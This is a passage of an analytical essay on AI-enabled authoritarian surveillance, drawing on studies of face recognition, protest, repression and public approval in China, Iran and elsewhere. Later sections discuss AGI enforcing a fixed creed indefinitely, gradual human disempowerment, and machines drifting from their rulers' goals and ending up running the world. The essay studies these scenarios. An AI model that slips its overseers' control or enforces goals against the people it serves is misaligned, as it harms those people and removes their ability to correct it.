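It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology where there is trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition causes unrest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain or poor visibility help to predict where else it will occur that day. Police purchases can't affect the weather, so the researchers tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest led to less unrest in places with more face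 recognition.

AI surveillance weakened the link between unrest and weather that favors protest. In a place with an average amount of the technology, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had bought one standard deviation more of the technology, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. A similar increase in joint purchases of face recognition and high-resolution cameras halved the weather's effect, but cameras alone made no difference.

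Face recognition in public banks, hospitals and schools did not have this effect, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect some places being richer or better run. But the police did not buy the technology at random, and other things they did at the same time could explain part of the result. The margin of error is also wide, and in two of the four versions of the main analysis the reduction is only just distinguishable from zero.

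News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest. If police with better technology became better at keeping incidents out of the news, unrest would seem to fall when it had not. Beraja and colleagues got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which is somewhat reassuring because censors probably don't treat all three alike. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

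In Kuran's terms, a camera that can identify each person in a crowd raises everyone's threshold for joining it. Protest could therefore decline while people's private opinions of the regime stayed the same or got worse. The contracts and news reports can't show whether those opinions changed.

The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced almost 50% more software, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. The evidence from other countries that use face recognition is much thinner. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he protested alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his right to privacy, but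 by then Russia had stopped recognising the court. His case shows that the police can find a lone protester, but not how many others they deterred from protesting.

### Arrests in place of benefits

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) models a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people who are only dissatisfied. The ruler has to spend money on pensions, hospitals and farming to keep the dissatisfied from joining the opponents. Once the ruler can identify the opponents, he can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

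Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 of China's prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu estimates that counties in the early prefectures then spent 4% to 12% more on police and courts than they would have without the system. The spending data end in 2007, so they cover only two years after the first phase was complete in those prefectures.

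The second phase put street cameras in 660 counties, in three waves up to 2012. Each county then arrested, on average, about 0.1 more political activists a year than it otherwise would have. The average was only 0.13 a year, so arrests nearly doubled. Across all 660 counties, that is about 60 extra arrests a year.

After the first phase, spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early counties than elsewhere, while spending on education showed no clear difference. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the police budget probably doesn't explain all of it. Xu's evidence from grain harvests is weaker. He treated a 5% shortfall in the camera counties as a sign of reduced support for farming, but those counties may also have been building on their fields faster.

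If Xu is right, surveillance strengthens one of Gerschewski's three supports, repression, and lets the state neglect another, co-optation. This could be risky for a regime whose creed has lost its appeal. People who never accepted the creed but tolerated the government because it looked after them would have less reason to tolerate it.

By 2017, police in the counties with cameras were again arresting about as many activists as police in other counties. They may have already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to hide. The records can't show which explanation is right.

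### Do people get used to being watched?

Two Chinese surveillance pilot projects coincided with national social surveys, which let researchers test whether surveillance affected ordinary obedience. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that new surveillance made people considerably more compliant, partly because they watched themselves and one another. The effect then faded, and stepping up the surveillance did not bring back the initial rise. They suggest that people get used to surveillance and lower their estimate of the risk of punishment.

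Iranian women who kept uncovering their hair after receiving warning texts may have made a similar calculation. If the pattern is general, cameras alone won't keep people obedient. A regime also has to punish people often enough that they still expect to be punished when a camera catches them, and Iran's leaders were reluctant to do that.

Surveillance can also lead people to censor themselves. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023 in Kazakhstan, where the government has used mass surveillance of internet traffic. He reminded a random subset that the government might be able to see what they did online, which made them about three percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. The drop was about six points among people who followed foreign media and one point among those who did not.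 Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference, perhaps because they did not believe it.

A three-point drop is small, but it measures only the effect of a reminder. People who already feared the government would have been careful without one. Those who skipped the questions presumably had not changed their minds.

### Do Chinese citizens approve?

Surveys in China usually find strong support for surveillance. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80% approved of social credit systems and about 1% disapproved. These systems include blacklists of people who break certain rules and lists that reward good conduct.

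Some of this approval probably reflects fear. If people exaggerated their approval of social credit as much as the list experiments suggest they exaggerate their support for the party, true approval would still be between 40% and 60%. This estimate is rough, because criticising blacklists is probably less dangerous than criticising the party.

Others may approve because they don't know what surveillance is for. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), Guo and Kostka told some of 4,507 people in China about the repressive side of eight forms of digital surveillance and censorship, and support fell significantly. People became slightly more upset and much less positive, and they reacted most strongly when they thought the measures were aimed at them personally. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan asked more than 2,000 people about four increasingly intrusive measures,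 starting with street cameras. Some measures became less acceptable when the risks were more obvious.

In Guo and Kostka's experiment, support fell much further when people considered hypothetical situations than when they considered real ones. People may have been afraid to criticize what their government actually does, which would be preference falsification. Or they may have talked themselves into accepting something they had to live with, in which case their approval is sincere, although learning more can still weaken it.

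The Chinese state's publicity encourages people to think well of surveillance. *Reassurance and pride* (2026) examines 8,096 posts in which official accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, discussed the country's two big camera programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. Publicity alone doesn't show whether the government wants people to think well of the cameras or to be frightened into obedience, because it would want them to know about the cameras in either case.

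Surveillance seems to make some people in China feel safer. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* summarizes a study that compared more than 22,000 records of camera purchases with household surveys from 2016 and 2018. Where the authorities spent more on cameras, locals felt safer and feared crime less. Migrants from other parts of the country felt safer only if they had strong social ties. It is easier to answer a question about crime honestly than one about the government. People may also mind a camera less than an informer, because an informer is someone they know.

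If the approval is real, automated enforcement need not open a legitimacy gap. Cameras on Chinese streets mostly help catch thieves and bad drivers, and few people object to laws against theft. Iran's cameras enforced a dress rule that a large share of the population had stopped accepting. Public approval probably depends on the rule being enforced rather than the camera, so a government could win approval for the technology by enforcing popular rules and then use it to enforce unpopular ones.

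Approval could also fade. People in their late twenties to mid-thirties were among those who reacted most strongly to Guo and Kostka's information, as were people who were better educated, followed foreign news or had been abroad. But this may not be a cohort effect, and people who have grown up with cameras everywhere might mind them less.

### What the rulers can't see

Fear makes surveys unreliable for rulers as well as scholars, so a ruler may not know who is discontented or what would satisfy them. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that authoritarian governments therefore run opinion polls that only officials can read. East Germany's youth surveys and the Iranian ministry's survey of values were such polls.

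Xu thinks digital surveillance solves this problem, because people reveal themselves through what they write, where they go and whom they contact. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025), argues that the problem returns in AI's training data. A model needs examples of dissent to recognise it. In a repressive country, people write fewer critical posts and disguise their criticism, and censors delete posts that are openly critical. The model therefore learns mostly from cautious or approving posts.

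Yang tested the argument on censorship in China. Models were less accurate at picking out posts to censor after more censorship and repression. They did even worse when people began to say what they thought in a crisis, which is when a ruler most needs the models. Yang has also argued that more data or computing power would not fix the problem, because the extra data come from the same frightened people.

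However, governments can get data from elsewhere. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and his co-author note that data from democracies helps train AI for repression. Uncensored writing from Taiwan, for example, could give a Chinese model the criticism missing from mainland websites. It would help less with the jokes and code words that mainlanders invent to get past the censors.

A ruler may not need to know what people believe, though, because surveillance can track what they do even if they hide their opinions. For example, someone who wants to take a complaint to Beijing has to travel there. Under the Golden Shield Project, when a person on the local police's blacklist books a journey to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the police, who send officers to stop them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations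 Platform goes further, linking identity cards to physical characteristics and continually checking people's behaviour for supposed signs of instability.

This reply is strong where the police already have a list of suspects, or where dissent requires people to travel, meet or spend money. It is weaker where the police are searching a whole population for people who have not yet done anything. Anastasopoulos and Lian show that this is because real threats are rare. If ten people in a million are threats to the regime, and a system is 99% accurate for both threats and everyone else, it catches nearly all ten but also flags 1% of the innocent, about 10,000 people.

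| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

The police can require stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, but then they miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this trade-off, but judging by the table, it could make the trade-off much easier to accept. A government might happily question 100 innocent people to find ten opponents. Whether a system could be that accurate depends on Yang's problem, since opponents who hide well leave few examples to learn from.

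Knowing how people behave also doesn't reveal how many would join a protest if others did. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the government's pandemic lockdowns. China probably had more surveillance than any other country, but the protests still spread. The surveillance may have been more useful afterwards, when police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

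### The people behind the cameras

In the cases of AI surveillance that researchers have studied, people decided whom to look for and made the arrests. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists face-recognition networks, online censorship and predictive policing among systems that have "no human in the loop". That may be true of the moment when software matches a face or deletes a post.

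The political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024) that he thinks China's surveillance state owes less to face recognition than to its enormous staff. According to Just Tech, that staff includes grid officers who watch over small areas, opinion monitors who check what residents say about policy, and officers who supervise people who have left prison or joined a protest. *The Social Foundation of Digital Control* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studied four Chinese communities during the pandemic and found that it mattered how local authorities used the digital tools they received.

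Automation changes the makeup of the police. Police departments that bought more face recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. With fewer officers on patrol, there are fewer chances for one of them to deliberately ignore an offence. But an officer at a desk can ignore an alert too, and someone still has to follow up in person.

China's health codes probably came closest to automatic punishment. During the pandemic, software gave people a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could keep someone at home. But officials could override the software, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. On 7 December that year, soon after protesters held up blank sheets of paper, the central government lifted most of its pandemic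 restrictions, and most public places stopped checking the codes.

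## If enforcement needed no people, would the gap still matter?

Officials still had the final say over China's health codes. If such a system needed no officials, and the economy didn't need the people the system kept at home, the legitimacy gap might widen every year without harming the regime. Several writers on AI think a government could one day reach that position, though they disagree about how likely it is and whether the government's creed would survive.

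### Why Caplan worried about successors

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the question without relying on AI. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asked whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control all of their subjects' lives, had been short-lived by nature or by accident. War ended Hitler's regime, but Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors cut back the killing. In extracts posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that succession was the key to a regime's longevity.

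Such a regime can choose future leaders for their loyalty and shield them from ideas that might weaken that loyalty. But if it has freer rivals, isolation makes it fall behind them, so some of its officials have to travel, read foreign research and see how people live elsewhere. According to a reader's summary on Econlib, Caplan thinks Stalin's successors lost their nerve, a process that ended with Gorbachev, who had toured Western Europe as a party official in the 1970s.

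Caplan therefore most feared technology that solved the problem of succession and a world government, which would have no freer rivals. On Econlib (2008) he put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%, but admitted that this involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure deserves much weight. Like Caplan, the article identifies succession as a weakness of such regimes, and it lists foreign enemies and resistance at home as the other forces that have brought them down.

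### A creed that can answer questions

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could overcome all of these forces and would make it technically feasible to keep an institution's goals unchanged for at least millions of years. They do not claim that this is likely. The institution would have to store its goals without loss, act on them faithfully and defend itself.

Writing preserves a creed better than memory does, but its authors can't foresee every case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. An AGI could discuss hard cases with a regime's founders at length and later judge new ones as they would have. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into software, the regime could store copies of its founders and consult them directly. Error-correcting codes and backups in many places would preserve the AGI or the copied brains exactly unless a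 worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack destroyed every backup.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Rulers would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, give the AGI the power to do so, and store copies of it. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

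The stored version can't run a country by itself, because a system that does so has to learn about the world, and what it learns may change its goals. The main safeguard in both accounts is to restart the original and use it to check later versions. Suppose a regime requires modest dress, and people begin to meet in virtual worlds through animated figures. A system that has enforced the rule for forty years decides that the rule doesn't cover these figures. The regime could start ten copies of the original, tell them about virtual worlds in different ways, and have them discuss the case. If they agreed that the rule applied, the regime would correct or reset the working system.

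If the copies kept disagreeing, the regime could settle for a tolerable answer and stop its systems from considering the subject again. Finnveden and colleagues add that an extremely cautious regime could forbid any philosophy that might unsettle its systems, or even halt technological progress.

AI systems would not grow old, and the regime could replace a destroyed one from a copy. A new leader might still have new ideas, but he would inherit a police force and an army built to serve the creed rather than him. That constraint would matter even if, as Sandberg calculated, ageing shortens the average dictator's rule by only four years, because successors can change a creed however long their predecessors ruled.

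MacAskill points out that medicine might also let people live much longer, which would slow the replacement of cohorts. In the simplest version of the earlier replacement model, doubling adult life from 60 years to 120 would double the time it takes support for a creed to fall to half, from 36 years to 72. But adults could still change their minds, as many Iranians seem to have done between 2015 and 2023.

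Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers join in or stand aside. Loyal machines would do neither, so rebels would have to defeat them, and a government with far more machines than opponents would probably win. Finnveden and colleagues also think constant surveillance would be affordable. In 2022, renting processors with at least about as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of six to 300 each decade, so the same surveillance might cost $300 to $15,000 a year ten years later. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one full-time employee for about every 180 people.

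The argument assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. Iran's government, which lost its Supreme Leader to a foreign attack this year, is far from such dominance. Finnveden and colleagues regard the argument's steps on storage and defence as solid but are less sure that AI systems could be made to pursue the stored goals faithfully.

### Whom would the regime still need?

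Most governments will partly automate enforcement long before they fully automate it, if they ever do. How much the legitimacy gap matters to them depends on whom they still need. For each of the four channels through which changed values can reach a regime, the table shows what happens as machines take over more of the work.

| Channel | Machines detect, people punish | Machines also punish, but people run the economy | Machines do all the work |
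|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | New police and judges come from younger cohorts | New engineers and managers do | Only human overseers, if any, need replacing |
| Discretion | Officials can ignore a breach, but leave a record | Managers and technicians can protect people | None, if the machines stay faithful |
| Refusal | Police can refuse orders | Workers can strike | Strikes cost the regime nothing |
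| Revision at the top | Leaders can revise the creed | Leaders can revise the creed | Leaders can revise it while they can alter the system |

Iran and China are still in the first of these situations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence as AI improves step by step, describes two ways human police and soldiers limit how a government treats its people. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders.

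A regime could respond by choosing its police more carefully. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection, using machine learning or brain imaging, might help it hire only true believers. In a chapter he quotes on Econlib, Caplan imagines a government that uses genetic tests to keep people inclined to critical thinking out of the ruling party. Both ideas are speculative, and the genetic one is especially doubtful because genetic tendencies are a poor guide to what a particular person will come to believe.

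A reliable test of belief would greatly weaken the effect of generational change. If only 30% of each new cohort supported the creed, a regime that needed 2% of the cohort for its security forces could still fill every post with believers. It would have to keep testing them, though, since some would change their minds after being hired.

### Ten people under heavier enforcement

As long as people can threaten a regime by protesting, enforcement works largely by making them wait for a bigger crowd. In Kuran's example, nine of ten people ended up protesting when their thresholds, the share of the group each needed to see protesting before joining, were 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. Suppose face recognition raises every threshold above zero by 10 points, while the person at zero will protest whatever the risk. The thresholds become 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 110%, and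 the person at 110% will never protest. The person at zero still goes out, but that is only 10% of the group and the next person needs to see 20%, so the protest stops there even though nobody's opinion of the regime has changed.

Now suppose that, without enforcement, thresholds fall by 10 points with each new generation for everyone except the first person.

| Generation | Thresholds without enforcement (%) | Protesters if enforcement adds 10 points | Points needed to hold the protest at one person |
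|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Children | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 9 | 20 |
| Grandchildren | 0, −10, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 10 | 30 |

A threshold of −10 means someone would still protest alone if enforcement raised their threshold by up to 10 points. The face recognition that kept the founders at home raises their children's thresholds only to the level the founders had without it, so nine people protest. To limit the protest to one person, the regime has to add another 10 points in each generation.

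The extra enforcement may not have to grow forever, because values may stop changing, as they did for a time among Western Europeans born after the mid-1960s. But it may have to grow faster if people get used to being watched, as they seem to have done in China's surveillance pilots. And once a system identifies everyone at a protest, the regime can raise thresholds further only by punishing people more harshly or more reliably, which Iran's leaders were reluctant to do over headscarves.

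In this example, the rulers would see one protester in every generation as long as they kept adding enforcement. If a war or a power cut switched the system off, nine people would protest in the founders' generation, and all ten would in their children's or grandchildren's.

### Workers who can stop working

If software fined people, froze their bank accounts and locked their doors, no police officer could take pity on them, but the regime would still need people to run hospitals, power stations and ports. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have treated citizens better because they depended on their labour, taxes and military service. The need for educated workers and capable soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, autocratic rulers invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy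 after two generations.

Workers can also use this dependence on purpose. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut the country's oil output by more than half while the Shah still had his army. Automated enforcement could identify and fine every striker within minutes, and many would probably go back to work. Martial law ended Poland's strikes of 1981, but it didn't make people work well, and by the late 1980s the economy was in crisis again. Punishment gets more out of bricklayers, whose output a supervisor can count, than out of engineers, who may know much better than their bosses whether they are doing their best.

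Discretion would move from the police to the workplace. A hospital manager short of nurses might ask for their fines to be cancelled, or fail to report what they wore to work. Programmers could write lenient rules. The regime could watch these people too, but it would need some of them more than they needed it, and younger cohorts would gradually take over their jobs.

Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Governments that live on oil or other outside income, which political scientists call "rentier states", tax their citizens little, so they have less need to bargain with them. They can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Income from AI could have a similar effect. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push that share down, possibly towards zero.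 Strikes would then cost a government less and less, even if more people joined them with more determination.

### When nobody is needed

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, once loyal AI systems did every essential task, other people could no longer hurt the regime by doing nothing, only by acting against it. The regime might then have to control only weapons, escape beyond its reach and perhaps the spread of some ideas. It might not even have to control ideas, because people who rejected the creed could do nothing about it. The regime could therefore allow them to protest.

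Weber argued that even a ruler whose subjects were helpless had to give his guards a reason to obey. If the guards are machines that don't need a reason, the legitimacy gap stops being a threat to the ruler, because even if all ten people in Kuran's example protested, there would be no soldiers for them to win over.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a society could reach much the same point without any ruler planning it. Governments hand work to AI to keep up with foreign rivals, to save money and to avoid officials who take bribes, build their own power or object on grounds of conscience. Crime may fall, public services may improve and elections may continue, while AI systems advise politicians on which laws to pass, then draft and apply them. People lose the means to enforce their demands, although nobody has attacked them.

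The two accounts differ on whether a creed would survive. Finnveden and colleagues think the machines would preserve whatever goals their makers gave them. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control along with everyone else, even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions, because competition favours whoever hands the most control to AI. A fixed-goal regime might then drift from its creed for reasons unrelated to the values of the young. Much of the disagreement depends on competition, since the institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine has no rivals.

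*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a war or a financial crash interrupted it, states would need people for longer, and people would have more time to use their remaining influence.

### Would the machines stay faithful?

Finnveden and colleagues concede that people currently know less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than about how to predict and control one another. A regime that replaced its police with machines it could not reliably control would still risk mutiny, but from the machines instead of the police.

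A government set on stability might control its AI systems better than today's commercial developers, who race to build the most capable models. If it had no rivals, it could use slower or less capable models, test them in thousands of simulated crises and examine their internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level systems would be enough and that their goals would not have to match the rulers' exactly. A government with rivals could not be as patient, so Caplan's dilemma would apply to its machines too: learning from the outside world might change their goals, but a regime that prevented them from learning would fall behind.

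Using several copies protects better against independent drift than against drift they share. Suppose three copies vote on every decision, and each has a 1% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the chance that a majority has drifted is about one in 3,400. If they all learned the same misleading lesson, they drift together, and the chance stays at 1%. Finnveden and colleagues propose comparing copies with different experiences and having less-informed versions check the others, but they admit that they can't rule out every source of drift.

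If the machines did stop obeying, people would not necessarily regain their influence. Finnveden and colleagues think the more likely result is a world run by AI systems that share neither the rulers' goals nor the people's.

### Rulers who keep the key

Automation would make it easier for a leader who can still alter the system to act on a change of mind. Deng needed allies, officials and willing farmers to move China away from Mao's doctrine, and Soviet hardliners nearly stopped Gorbachev. A successor who controlled an automated state could rewrite its rules quickly, with no staff to obstruct him. To prevent this, the founder would have to give up the power to alter the system before he died, and could then no longer correct his own mistakes.

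Finnveden and colleagues suspect that almost nobody might choose to build something they could never change. They also point out that rulers could decide in stages. A government could invest in staying stable for a few decades, then for a few hundred years, becoming more certain of its values along the way. MacAskill adds that people might learn to alter their own beliefs, so a religious zealot could choose an unshakable faith.

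Iran's experience suggests why a ruler might want to keep the power to change the rules an AI enforces. If an AI had strictly enforced the 1979 constitution, Khamenei could not have become Supreme Leader, because he was not a source of emulation. Khomeini agreed to drop that requirement a few weeks before he died in 1989. A stored copy of his mind could have approved the change, which is an advantage of storing minds as well as texts. But Khomeini changed his position over ten years in government, and a copy made in 1979 might have refused, so anyone who wants to preserve a founder's judgement has to decide when to copy it.

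### Refusing to have children

People who can't strike or protest might still choose not to have children. Even where the economy needs workers, this puts pressure on a regime slowly. If women have one child each on average, each generation is about half the size of the one before, but employers notice nothing for about twenty years. Birth rates can also fall this low without any protest. South Korea, a democracy, has had fewer than one child per woman since 2018.

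Rulers who need people have tried to raise birth rates by force. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and the average number of children per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, then fell back as people found ways around the ban. People born in 1967 were about 22 when crowds filled Bucharest in December 1989.

If machines did all of a regime's work, a fall in births would not harm the regime unless its creed required people, as many creeds do. A government that aims to make its people live by God's law, or to build a socialist society, has failed if no people are left. It may also have failed if everyone obeys without believing, because machines could enforce the creed's rules forever but could not believe in it on people's behalf.

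Such a regime might therefore try to close the gap by changing the people. AI tutors could be part of this. Caplan imagined a government going further, breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. He thought hidden sceptics would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top. MacAskill also thinks governments or parents may one day be able to choose children's preferences. Nobody can do this now, and political opinions may depend too much on circumstances for anyone to fix them before birth.

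### Fixing a vote instead of a creed

A regime could also avoid the gap by fixing how people make decisions and leaving the decisions to them. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few processes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. The machines would stop coups and still carry out whatever the voters wanted. Germany's 1949 constitution sets out a similar arrangement. It forbids any amendment that would abolish its democratic principles or its protection of human dignity, but almost everything else is open to change.

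Fixing only a procedure, such as elections, would leave a smaller gap, but there could still be one. People may come to dislike the procedure, as the Iranians who approve of a strong leader without elections perhaps do. If a majority voted to end voting, the machines would block it. Whether that is a fault depends on how far one thinks a generation may bind later ones, and many people who would object to a permanent creed would accept a permanent right to vote.

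Someone also has to decide who may vote and on what. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. If those systems could vote, a government could create a majority without breaking any electoral rules. A clause in Iran's constitution makes both the jurist's leadership and the democratic character of the government unalterable. An AI ordered to enforce that clause would have to choose between the two the first time a majority voted against the jurist.
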